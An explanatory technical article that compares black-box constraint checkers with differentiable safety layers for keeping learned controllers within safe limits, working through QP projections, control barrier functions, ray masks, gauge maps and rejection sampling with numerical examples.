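# Black-box constraint checkers and differentiable safety layers in learned control

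## What are the two ways to keep a learned controller within safe limits?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error, whereas a conventional controller follows equations written by an engineer. Researchers have applied learned controllers to drones, road vehicles, robot arms and power grids. Training alone does not guarantee that every output will respect the machine's limits, so engineers often place a safeguard between the controller and the system. The safeguard receives the controller's output, called the proposed action, and determines the executed action, which the system carries out. Researchers also call this safeguard a safety filter, a shield or a run time assurance system.

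Either a black-box checker or a differentiable safety layer can keep a learned controller within safe limits. A black-box checker reports whether a proposed action is allowed, without revealing any formula or gradient. If the action is not allowed, a trusted fallback controller takes over. A differentiable safety layer solves an optimization problem to find the allowed action closest to the proposed one. It is built so that the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed action can be computed, and a learning algorithm can use that derivative.

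The idea is older than its use with neural networks, and the supervised controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without a model of the pilot's behavior. Safeguards that don't depend on how the controller works are attractive for neural networks because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, verifying the safeguard does not become harder when the controller grows more complex.

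### The control loop

Reinforcement learning, the usual method of training a controller by trial and error, models control as a loop. At each time step the system is in some state, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The controller, called a policy, maps that state to an action, such as an acceleration. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one draws its action from a probability distribution. The system then moves to a new state, and the learning algorithm receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

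Most algorithms for continuous actions train two networks together, a policy that outputs actions and a critic q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the critic is used to train a deterministic policy. The derivative of the critic with respect to the action gives the direction in which changing the action would raise the estimated return. The derivative of the policy with respect to its parameters then converts that direction into an update to the network's weights. How training treats a safeguard matters because the safeguard sits between the policy's output and the action that affects the system, where these two derivatives are combined.

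### From a limit on states to a limit on actions

Safety requirements usually concern states, such as a vehicle's position relative to a wall or a drone's height above the ground. A controller only chooses actions, and an action that breaks no limit now can make a later violation certain. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching stopped traffic at speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can mean the car will hit the queue moments later however hard it then brakes.

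Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently violates no constraint. The safe set contains only the states from which the system can keep avoiding violations forever, given its actuator limits. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not the safe set, because it can no longer avoid a crash.

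The safe action set contains the actions allowed in the current state. An action is allowed only if at least one sequence of later actions would satisfy the constraints at every later time.

In this example, a vehicle is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. Every second, the controller chooses an acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s² and holds it for that second. An action counts as safe if full braking afterwards would stop the vehicle at or before the wall. With acceleration a, the vehicle travels 4 + a/2 metres in the first second and reaches a speed of 4 + a m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², it then travels another (4 + a)²/4 metres before stopping.

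| Acceleration in the first second (m/s²) | Distance in that second (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 | unsafe |
| +0.745 | 4.37 | 4.74 | 5.63 | 10 | only just safe |
| 0 (coasting) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | safe |
| −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | safe |

After one second of full acceleration, the vehicle has not yet hit the wall, but it is only 5 m away and moving at 6 m/s. It needs 9 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 4 m/s even with the brakes fully on. At the largest safe acceleration, a, the total distance travelled, including braking, is exactly 10 m. This gives a² + 10a − 8 = 0, so a = √33 − 5, or about +0.745. The safe action set in this state is therefore the interval from −2 to about +0.745, and it would be different in another state.

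Real systems rarely allow such an exact answer. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines a safety function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if a verification procedure has proved action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The procedure typically computes a set that contains every state the system might reach, including under disturbances, and requires every state in that set to be safe. If the procedure's model covers the real system, the function never accepts a dangerous action, but it may reject safe ones, sometimes a large share of them.

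This set is much harder to obtain in some cases than in others. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) distinguishes a specified safe action set, which the designer writes down directly, from a derived one, which someone must work out from limits on states. A cap on motor torque is specified, while the vehicle's interval is derived. For complicated dynamics, deriving the set can be computationally intractable.

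### Why a penalty for violations is not enough

An alternative is to leave the actions alone and reduce the reward whenever the system violates a limit. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that this has the advantage of needing no explicit model of the system, because the learner picks up the safety requirement from experience. That may be good enough where unsafe actions do little damage. But the learner gets this experience by violating the limits. A penalty for hitting a wall has no effect on the policy until the vehicle, or a simulation of it, has hit the wall, and it usually must do so many times.

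The size of the penalty is a second difficulty. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, with four different collision penalties and 15,000 episodes of training. At a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. This is unsurprising, since the arm earned 2 points for every hundredth of a second spent within 3 cm of the target, so a tenth of a second there roughly offset a collision. At a penalty of 1,000, collisions became rarer, but the arm stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 produced similar rewards, with half as many collisions at 200. Pham and colleagues grant that a carefully designed reward could eventually reduce collisions, but they object that the learner has to collide repeatedly along the way.

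One penalty-trained policy was also transferred to a physical six-joint industrial arm. The arm reached a target behind a balloon and knocked the balloon down.

Krasowski and colleagues found that controllers trained without a safeguard still broke limits after training had converged, on both a pendulum and a simulated drone. This is weaker evidence against penalties in particular, because the drone's reward measured closeness to a resting point and did not explicitly penalize violations. The more general objection does not depend on any experiment. Some training methods replace the penalty with a constraint on the expected cost of violations, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, notes that such constraints cannot guarantee individual actions. The average over many runs can be acceptable even if one run ends in a crash.

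### What the safeguard must know

Discussions of safeguards tend to conflate three questions: what information the safeguard needs, what it returns, and whether training uses its gradient. Certain answers often occur together in practice, but they don't have to.

The least demanding safeguard needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether a proposed action is safe. For the vehicle, a simulator that can play the proposed acceleration forward for one second and then apply the brakes would be enough, without an explicit equation for the stopping distance. A safeguard that searches for the nearest safe action by conventional optimization needs the constraint as an explicit function of the action, here a² + 10a − 8 ≤ 0, and often its derivatives as well. Hobbs and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they divide run time assurance into zeroth-order methods, which use no gradients of the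 dynamics, and first-order methods, which do.

Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Sim2CBF* that derivatives may be missing, unreliable or slow to compute for physics simulators and for learned world models (networks that predict how a scene will evolve). Some tests return a number that measures how safe an action is but not the derivative of that number, so they give more information than a yes-or-no answer but less than a differentiable formula.

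### What the safeguard returns

If the proposed action is safe, both a checker and a projection leave it unchanged, so the vehicle coasts when the policy proposes coasting. If the policy proposes +2, which is unsafe, a checker with a fallback rejects it and brakes at −2. The vehicle remains safe because the checker has already verified that braking works from the present state. A projection instead replaces the unsafe action with the closest safe one, so the vehicle accelerates at about +0.745. This is much closer to what the policy proposed, but one second later, full braking is the only safe action remaining.

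Krasowski and colleagues use this distinction to sort safeguards into three classes. The first, action replacement, includes the fallback controller and a variant that draws a random action from the safe set. The second is action projection. The third, action masking, prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action. With continuous actions, their version of masking rescales the whole range of possible actions to fit inside the safe set, which alters safe proposals too. They restrict it to ranges with a common centre. The vehicle's two intervals don't share a centre, but they can still illustrate the effect. Squeezing the interval from −2 to +2 into the interval from −2 to +0.745 would turn a proposal to coast into braking at about 0.63 m/s².

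Safeguards with the same fallback manoeuvre can return different actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that all start from a known backup policy. Model predictive shielding, the rule applied to the vehicle above, tests the proposed action for one step followed by the backup, and executes the backup if the test fails. A backup control barrier function never executes the backup and uses it only to compute constraints on the current action. It then solves a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, to find the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies them.

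### Whether learning uses the gradient

A training algorithm need not use the formulas of a projection safeguard, even when they are all available. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with the same projection. When the safeguard is in the environment, the policy outputs +2, the vehicle accelerates at +0.745, and the algorithm records what happens next as the result of +2. The critic has to learn the effect of the correction from data, as it would the effect of friction. When the safeguard is in the policy, the algorithm treats +0.745 as the policy's action and passes gradients back through the projection. For a deterministic policy, this adds one factor to the chain of derivatives described earlier. That factor is the safeguard's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each component of the executed action responds to each component of the proposed one.

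A differentiable safety layer can be used in training without differentiating through it. Pham and colleagues built their OptLayer so that gradients could pass through it, yet one of their training procedures updates the network using only its raw proposals. They describe this as treating the layer as part of the environment. Some learning methods, however, require gradients through the layer. Walter and colleagues train a policy in differentiable simulators by carrying the derivative of the reward back through the simulated physics. A safeguard placed in that path must also be differentiable, or the derivative cannot pass through it to the policy.

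A projection can also be a black box in a stronger sense, with no formulas inside it. Krasowski and colleagues define projection generally as minimizing the distance to the proposed action subject to φ(s, a) = 1, where φ is the same yes-or-no function that a checker uses. Explicit constraints make the problem easier to solve, but the definition does not require them. One can test a set of candidate actions and execute the accepted one closest to the proposal. For the vehicle, testing the nine accelerations from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.5 gives +0.5, since +1 would need 10.75 m. Every acceleration below the limit is safe and every one above it is unsafe, so repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and +2 would come within 0.002 of the exact answer after ten tests.

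Robotics researchers already use versions of this. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot safeguard that keeps candidate actions whose learned safety value exceeds a threshold and executes the one nearest the proposed action. It was meant to reduce the jitter caused by switching abruptly to a safe policy. On a block-stacking task, it draws 200 candidates, half of them noisy copies of the proposed action, and uses a fallback action if none passes. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses a different fallback, storing a safe sequence of inputs from the previous step and applying the next one.

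Candidate sampling works poorly when an action has many components. To reduce this weakness, Knoedler and colleagues developed a method that simulates a small number of candidate inputs, records a numerical constraint value for each, and interpolates linearly between them. The interpolation yields a quadratic program whose solution approximates the projection. The method then blends that solution with a backup action to preserve its safety guarantee. Like a differentiable safety layer, it solves an optimization problem for a nearby action, but it does not differentiate the model of the system.

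## How does a differentiable safety layer correct an action and pass back a gradient?

The usual differentiable safety layer computes a projection by solving a quadratic program (QP). If u is the proposed action and a is the executed one, the layer finds the a that minimizes

½‖a − u‖² subject to Ga ≤ h.

Each row of the matrix G, with the matching entry of h, sets one linear limit on the action. G and h can change with the state but are constant within a time step. Expanding the square gives ½aᵀa − uᵀa plus a term that doesn't depend on a, so the proposed action u enters only through the linear part of the objective.

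Suppose two motors share a power supply that can deliver one unit in total, so that a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. If the policy outputs (1, 0.6), the total exceeds the limit by 0.6. The closest allowed action is (0.7, 0.3), which reduces each motor's power by 0.3. This limit is already linear, but most limits on a real machine are not, and someone has to rewrite them in linear form.

### Turning a robot's limits into linear constraints

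Pham and colleagues did this for a six-joint industrial arm. Their action is the change in the joint angles over one time step, Δθ, which makes the simplest limits easy to write. A joint's speed is roughly Δθ/ΔT, where ΔT is the length of the step, so a speed limit caps Δθ at a constant, ΔT times the maximum speed. A position limit caps Δθ at the distance left before the end of the joint's range, which changes as the arm moves. For example, a joint limited to 1 radian per second can turn by 0.1 radians in a 0.1-second step, but only by 0.04 if that is all the range it has left.

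The arm's equations of motion give the torque as a mass matrix times the joint acceleration, plus a term for gravity and the forces caused by the arm's own motion. The acceleration is approximately (Δθ/ΔT − current speed)/ΔT. The mass matrix and the extra term depend on the arm's current pose and speed but not on the action Δθ, so the torque is a linear function of Δθ plus a constant. Pham and colleagues calculate the matrix and the extra term with a robotics library and append them to the state that the layer receives.

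Collisions are harder, because the set of poses that avoid an obstacle has no simple linear description. OptLayer limits the speed of approach instead. Once the distance d between a part of the robot and an obstacle falls below an influence distance d_M, the rate of change of d must satisfy

rate of change of d ≥ −ξ(d − d_m)/(d_M − d_m).

Here d_m is a smaller security distance and ξ is a speed. At d_M the robot may approach at up to ξ. The permitted speed falls steadily to zero at d_m, and if the robot is closer than d_m, it must back away. With ξ at 0.5 m/s, d_m at 2 cm and d_M at 10 cm, a forearm 6 cm from an obstacle may approach at no more than 0.25 m/s. For a given pose, the rate of change of d is linear in the joint speeds and therefore in Δθ.

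The full program for the arm had 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. Pham and colleagues generated the joint constraints automatically from standard robot description files, but they hand-built the convex shapes used to measure distances.

These constraints cover only the next time step. A joint moving quickly towards the end of its range may need more braking torque than its motor can supply, in which case the position and torque limits contradict each other and the QP has no solution. The collision rule is better because it slows the arm in advance, but it doesn't check that the motors can brake that fast. A QP enforces the limits its designer writes down, and those may allow actions outside the safe action set.

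### Solving the program

OptLayer uses an interior-point method, which attaches two numbers to each inequality: a slack, which measures the room left before the limit, and a multiplier, which measures how strongly the limit affects the solution. The method gets its starting point by solving a system of linear equations. Each iteration then solves another to find a step that reduces the remaining error while keeping the slacks and multipliers positive.

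The arm's programs typically converged in about 5 iterations, but Pham and colleagues always ran 10. A solver handling one problem at a time could stop as soon as it converged. Neural networks train on batches of many states in parallel, and a fixed count lets all the programs in a batch finish together. However, a program that needed more than 10 iterations would return a slightly wrong answer.

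Every program in a batch must also have the same number of constraints, but the number of collision constraints that apply changes as the arm moves. When a collision constraint does not apply, OptLayer fills its rows in the matrices with copies of constraints that always apply. These copies keep the matrices the same size without changing the solution.

The layer returns a violation cost along with the corrected action. To compute this cost, it scales each row of G to unit length, calculates how far the proposed action exceeds each limit, and takes the norm of the excesses. For the two motors, the cost is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, which is also the distance the projection moved the action. One of the training procedures subtracts this cost from the reward as an intervention penalty.

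### Differentiating the solution

The derivative of the executed action could come from the solver. Pham and colleagues built the solver from differentiable operations, so an automatic differentiation program can work backwards through all ten iterations. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) object in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* that this approach, known as unrolling, needs separate work for each solver and only approximates the derivative.

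Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, took a different route for QPs, differentiating the conditions that the solution satisfies instead of the steps that led to it. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For the projection they are:

- a − u + Gᵀλ = 0
- λᵢ(gᵢᵀa − hᵢ) = 0 for every constraint i
- Ga ≤ h and λ ≥ 0

Here gᵢ is the i-th row of G, written as a column, and λᵢ is the multiplier for constraint i. The first condition means that the correction u − a is a sum of vectors λᵢgᵢ, each perpendicular to the boundary of its constraint. The second means that λᵢ can be nonzero only if the solution lies exactly on the boundary of constraint i, in which case the constraint is called active. In the motor example, g = (1, 1) and λ = 0.3, so the correction is (0.3, 0.3).

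Now let the proposed action change by a tiny amount du. The executed action changes by da and the multipliers by dλ, and the equations must still hold afterwards. Differentiating them gives

da + Gᵀdλ = du

λᵢgᵢᵀda + (gᵢᵀa − hᵢ)dλᵢ = 0 for every i.

These equations are linear in da and dλ. By the implicit function theorem, if they have a unique solution, the executed action is a differentiable function of the proposed one near u, and solving the equations gives its derivative. A unique solution exists if the active constraints have linearly independent gradients and positive multipliers.

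For an inactive constraint, λᵢ is zero and the bracket is not, so dλᵢ = 0 and the constraint drops out. For an active one the bracket is zero, which leaves gᵢᵀda = 0. The executed action can slide along the boundary but cannot leave it. With a single active constraint whose unit normal is n, absorbing the row's length into λ leaves

da + n dλ = du and nᵀda = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by nᵀ gives dλ = nᵀdu. Substituting this back gives

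da = (I − nnᵀ)du.

The safeguard's Jacobian is therefore I − nnᵀ. It deletes the part of any change that points along n and leaves the rest alone.

For the motors, n = (1, 1)/√2, and the Jacobian has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. If the policy raises its first component from 1 to 1.1, the executed action moves from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.75, 0.25). If it raises both components equally, the executed action doesn't change. The vehicle approaching the wall has only one action component, which lies along n, so the Jacobian is zero. Its executed acceleration is +0.745 whether the policy proposes +1 or +2. This zero-gradient problem can stall learning.

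Each additional independent active constraint removes another direction from the gradient, and when there are as many of these constraints as the action has components, no gradient passes back. A proposal strictly inside the safe action set passes through unchanged, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix. The correction has a kink where the proposal lies exactly on the boundary. Amos and Kolter proved that such kinks form a set of measure zero when the objective is strictly convex and the equality constraints are independent, so training will rarely land on one.

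Training requires only the product of the Jacobian and the gradient from the critic, not the whole Jacobian, and computing this product takes one more linear solve. Amos and Kolter's solver has already factorized the matrix for that solve, so the backward pass adds very little time. The same solve also gives derivatives with respect to G and h, which is useful if a network helps set the limits.

OptNet, a general-purpose network layer, learned 4×4 Sudoku in one demonstration from solved puzzles without the rules, but users had to put their problem into matrix form themselves. Agrawal and colleagues automated this step with cvxpylayers, a library that lets users write a convex problem in notation close to ordinary mathematics. The library converts the problem to a standard form called a cone program, calls a solver and converts the answer back. Both conversions are affine (linear plus a constant),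 so their derivatives are simple. The derivative of the solver step comes from the implicit function theorem, which requires solving a linear system. When that system has no unique solution, the library uses a least-squares answer, so training can continue but with a heuristic value in place of a true derivative. Walter and colleagues differentiated their safeguards with this library.

*Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024) further separates the two jobs with a layer that works with any QP solver. The black box in the title is the solver, and the constraints must still be explicit matrices, so the method cannot differentiate through a black-box checker.

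### Learning the constraint from data

OptLayer needs an engineer who can write down the arm's mechanics. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced that knowledge with a learned model. They consider measurable quantities that must stay below a limit, such as a temperature in a data centre. For each quantity c with limit C, they assume that

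c at the next step ≈ c now + g(s)ᵀa,

where a neural network computes the vector g(s) from the state. The network can be as nonlinear as it likes in the state, but the prediction is linear in the action, so the constraint fits straight into a QP.

Dalal and colleagues fitted the model by least squares before reinforcement learning began, using 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. Those episodes ended when a constraint was violated, so the data used to make later training safe was not itself collected safely. They argue that industrial plants already work this way, with a conservative controller taking over when an alarm goes off.

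They also avoid the iterative solver, by assuming that at most one constraint is active at a time. The KKT conditions then have an explicit solution. For each constraint the layer computes

λ = max(0, (gᵀu + c − C)/gᵀg),

picks the constraint with the largest λ, and executes a = u − λg. For the motors, take c = 0, C = 1 and g = (1, 1). Then λ = 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the result is (0.7, 0.3), as before. The Jacobian is again I − nnᵀ, with n equal to g divided by its length. The calculation takes three lines of code.

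The assumption that at most one constraint is active at a time can fail. Suppose the first motor also has its own limit, a₁ ≤ 0.5. For the proposal (1, 0.6), the new constraint has the larger λ (0.5), so the layer corrects only for it and returns (0.5, 0.6). The two components add up to 1.1 and overload the power supply. A full QP would return (0.5, 0.5). Dalal and colleagues defend the assumption for navigation, where usually only one obstacle is closest, and report no trouble near corners. For other systems, they suggest modelling several limits as one (for instance, using the smaller of the distances to two walls) or, when few constraints can be active together, trying every combination.

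The constraint covers only the next step, as in OptLayer. The limits are slightly inside the real ones so that a moving object has room to stop. This is reasonable for systems that respond quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe action will always exist.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a more principled way to slow down in advance. It is a function b of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe. Instead of requiring only b ≥ 0, the safeguard requires at every moment that

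rate of change of b ≥ −p·b,

where p is a positive number. The margin b can then shrink no faster than in proportion to its own size, so it can approach zero but not cross it. If the dynamics are control-affine, meaning that the action enters the equations of motion linearly, then the rate of change of b is linear in the action. A limit on states has become a linear limit on actions. OptLayer's collision rule has exactly this form, with b = d − d_m and p = ξ/(d_M − d_m).

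In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The margin is b = gap − 1.8v, where v is the car's speed, and the condition on its acceleration a works out as

1.8a ≤ (speed of car in front − v) + p·b.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m behind another car doing 18 m/s. The margin is 9 m. With p = 1, the car may accelerate at up to 3.9 m/s². With p = 0.1, it must brake at 0.61 m/s² or harder. Both values keep the car safe in theory, but the smaller one makes it drive far more cautiously.

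Sometimes the action does not appear in the first derivative of b. For example, a robot steered by acceleration has no immediate control over how fast its distance from an obstacle is changing. A high-order barrier function therefore applies the same construction again. It defines a second margin, equal to the rate of change of b plus p₁b, and requires that this margin shrink no faster than p₂ times its own value. This constraint contains the second derivative of b, where the action appears, and is linear in the action.

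Engineers usually choose p by hand, and a cautious choice keeps the system further from obstacles than necessary. In BarrierNet, a neural network takes the situation as input and outputs a reference action and a positive value for each p. A QP then finds the action closest to the reference among those that satisfy the barrier constraints. Xiao and colleagues train the network to imitate an existing controller, using OptNet's backward pass.

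This gives the gradient a second path, through p. When the car's barrier constraint is active, the Jacobian with respect to the reference acceleration is zero, so a small change in that acceleration doesn't affect the executed one. But the executed acceleration still depends on p, and in the example its derivative with respect to p is 9/1.8 = 5. Training can therefore keep adjusting how cautious the layer is even when no gradient reaches the reference acceleration.

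Xiao and colleagues compared BarrierNet with a QP filter that had fixed barrier parameters, using a simulated wheeled robot avoiding a round obstacle. Both avoided the obstacle, even when it was larger than in training, but BarrierNet stayed closer to the path of the controller it was imitating. A network without either layer collided.

The safety theorem behind BarrierNet assumes known control-affine dynamics and values of p that vary smoothly enough with the input. It also treats time as continuous, but the QP runs only at intervals, so the state can cross the boundary between runs. This happened in the traffic simulation, where the headway could dip below 1.8 seconds when the network imitated a controller that drove right at the limit. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) extends the approach to systems in which the action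 does not enter the dynamics linearly. The barrier constraints and the actuator limits may also leave no allowed action. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists this as an open problem for such filters, along with deadlock, in which the filter keeps the system safe but stuck.

### Shrinking actions towards an interior point

A projection can send many proposed actions to the same boundary point, so its Jacobian is zero in the direction along which those proposals differ. Some layers avoid this by mapping the whole range of actions into the safe action set so that different proposals always give different executed actions.

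Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, introduced the ray mask. It draws a line from the centre c of the safe action set through the proposed action u and shrinks the distance along that line:

a = c + (ℓ_safe/ℓ_all)(u − c).

Here ℓ_safe is the distance from c to the edge of the safe action set in that direction, and ℓ_all is the distance to the edge of the full action range. The layer moves a proposal at the edge of the full range to the edge of the safe set, and moves proposals nearer the centre in proportion. The safe set must be convex, with a centre and boundary points that a program can compute.

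The ray mask also moves proposals that were already safe. Walter and colleagues designed a hyperbolic version to reduce this. It replaces the proportional shrinkage with a hyperbolic tangent curve, placing the executed action at a distance of

ℓ_safe · tanh(ℓ_u/ℓ_safe)/tanh(ℓ_all/ℓ_safe)

from the centre, where ℓ_u is the distance from the centre to the proposal. The vehicle's safe accelerations run from −2 to +0.745, so its centre is at about −0.63. The three methods then give:

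| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Projection | Ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.745 | +0.745 | +0.745 |
| +1 | +0.745 | +0.22 | +0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.10 |

The ray mask turns coasting into gentle braking, while the hyperbolic version barely changes it. But the hyperbolic version is not always closer to the proposal. At −1 it still changes the action, whereas the ordinary ray mask does not, because the safe set and the full range end at the same point on that side. Above the centre, the ray mask's derivative is about 0.52, while the projection's is 1 for safe proposals and 0 for unsafe ones. Walter and colleagues proved that, outside a tiny region around the centre, the ray mask's Jacobian has full rank wherever the mask is differentiable, so there it can weaken gradients but not eliminate them.

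Finding the centre of the safe action set can be the step that takes the most computation. If the designer has specified the set as a zonotope (a symmetric convex shape that the computer stores as a centre and a list of direction vectors), the centre is already known. If the set has to be derived from limits on states, Walter and colleagues either fit a zonotope inside it or project the proposed action onto the boundary, extend the line through the set to the opposite side and take the midpoint.

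Stolz and colleagues also describe a generator mask for zonotopes. The policy outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each of the zonotope's direction vectors, and the mask multiplies each vector by its number and adds the results to the centre. Every possible output gives a safe action, but different outputs can give the same action, because a zonotope usually has more direction vectors than the action has components.

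The gauge map rests on the same idea as the ray mask. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, developed it to control the frequency of an electricity grid without solving an optimization problem at each step. Their network outputs a vector v with every component between −1 and 1, which has no physical meaning until the map converts it. Suppose a safe set Q contains the origin in its interior and consists of all w with Fᵢᵀw ≤ gᵢ. The gauge of v is

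γ(v) = the largest of the ratios Fᵢᵀv/gᵢ,

which is the factor by which Q would have to grow or shrink for v to lie exactly on its boundary. The gauge map is then

G(v) = (‖v‖∞/γ(v))·v,

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest component of v in absolute value. The direction of v stays the same. Its length changes so that a point halfway to the edge of the box ends up halfway to the edge of Q.

The safe action set may not contain the origin, so Tabas and Zhang first shift the set by subtracting an action known to be inside it. That action comes from a simple linear controller. They compute the controller in advance, along with a set of states within which it can keep the grid under any disturbance of bounded size. For the motors, suppose neither can have negative power and the interior action is (0.25, 0.25). A network output of (1, 0.5) has a gauge of 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the map shortens it to (0.33, 0.17).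 Adding back the interior action gives (0.58, 0.42), which uses the full power supply.

Tabas and Zhang describe the map as differentiable. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022), which reuses the map to keep a planned sequence of actions within its limits, calls it subdifferentiable. This weaker description is more accurate because the gauge has a kink wherever two ratios tie for the largest. The map takes little computation, only a few divisions and a maximum, but it requires an explicit list of linear limits and an interior action for every state.

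### Choosing a different measure of distance

A projection treats all changes of equal size as equally bad. For the two motors, it takes 0.3 from each even if the task depends mostly on the first. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep the constraints and change the objective to

(a − u)ᵀW(a − u),

where the matrix W makes some changes more costly than others. They set W to minus the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the critic with respect to the action. A direction in which the estimated return falls off steeply gets a large weight, so the filter avoids moving the action that way.

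Suppose the estimated return falls four times as steeply for the first motor as for the second, so W has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The filter then changes (1, 0.6) to (0.88, 0.12), which lowers the estimated return by 0.144, compared with 0.225 for the ordinary projection. If the critic is exactly quadratic in the action, as it is here, the weighted projection finds the best safe action. Otherwise, Lin and Xu bound the loss, and the bound grows with how quickly the curvature changes. Safety does not depend on W, because every candidate action must satisfy the same constraints.

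The argument assumes that the proposed action already maximizes the critic's value, which is plausible after training but not early in it. That value must also curve downwards in every direction around the action. This may not hold for a learned critic, so Lin and Xu add regularization to enforce it when they estimate W from data. Their filter improved tracking in a quadrotor simulation.

Reweighting does not solve the zero-gradient problem. With W held constant, the same derivation gives the Jacobian I − W⁻¹nnᵀ/(nᵀW⁻¹n), so any change in the proposed action still moves the executed action only along the constraint boundary. If the critic's gradient at the executed action points straight out of the safe action set, none of it reaches the policy.

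## How does a black-box checker work, and what happens when it rejects an action?

A black-box checker may evaluate an inequality, look up a precomputed region or run a simulation, but the rest of the controller uses only its yes-or-no answer. Unlike a projection, a rejection doesn't provide a better action, so the designer has to decide separately what the system does next.

### Drawing another action

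If the policy is stochastic, the simplest response to a rejected action is to draw another from the policy's probability distribution. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea, called ARAM. ARAM executes an action if the checker allows it, and otherwise discards it and draws again from the same distribution.

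This is a case of acceptance-rejection sampling, which uses a distribution g that is easy to sample to produce samples from a distribution f that isn't. One chooses a constant M large enough that M·g(a) ≥ f(a) for every action a, draws a from g, and accepts it with probability f(a)/(M·g(a)). In ARAM, g is the policy. Let f be the policy restricted to allowed actions, and let P be the probability that the checker allows an action drawn from g. Then f(a) = g(a)/P for allowed actions and 0 for the rest. With M = 1/P, the acceptance probability is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, so the method needs only the checker's yes-or-no answer. It doesn't have to compute P, and the allowed set can have any shape.

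The amount of computation depends on the number of draws. If each draw passes with probability P, the average number of draws, m, satisfies m = 1 + (1 − P)m, because the first draw always happens and the process starts again with probability 1 − P. Therefore m = 1/P. For the vehicle approaching the wall, a uniform draw between −2 and +2 lands in the safe interval 69% of the time, so it takes about 1.5 draws on average. Suppose instead that an action has ten independent components and the checker allows half the range of each. A uniform draw passes only if all ten components pass, and the probability of that is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. It then takes 1,024 draws on average, and about one decision in twenty takes more than 3,000. A policy that had learned to put each component in its allowed half 95% of the time would need only 1.7 draws on average.

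ARAM therefore trains the policy to propose allowed actions. For every rejected action, it records an imaginary transition, a self-loop in which the system stays in the same state and the learner receives a penalty K. The rejected action never reaches the system, so the learner receives the penalty without a crash. ARAM stores these transitions separately from the real ones to control how often the learner trains on each kind.

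Hung and colleagues proved that the penalty does not change which policy is best. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, weight them by λ_r, and weight the penalty K for each rejected action by λ_c. Suppose an optimal deterministic policy proposed a forbidden action in some state. The checker would reject it and the state would not change, so the policy would propose the same action forever and earn a discounted return of −λ_c·K/(1 − γ). If the policy instead took an allowed action once, it would earn a reward of at least zero for that step. Even if the checker rejected every later proposal, the penalties would start one step later. With K = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the policy would lose at most 9.9λ_c instead of 10λ_c, so the original policy was not optimal. The proof requires a positive penalty weight and at least one allowed action in every state.

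The penalty weights still matter during training because the policy keeps proposing forbidden actions if they are too low, and becomes overly cautious and earns little reward if they are too high. Hung and colleagues avoid choosing the weights in advance by training a single policy that takes them as an input.

None of this limits the number of draws, and a newly initialized policy may almost never propose an allowed action. ARAM rarely needs the optimizer, and it learned faster than projection-based methods in Hung and colleagues' benchmarks. They still kept the optimizer for a projection step during testing, to correct any remaining forbidden actions.

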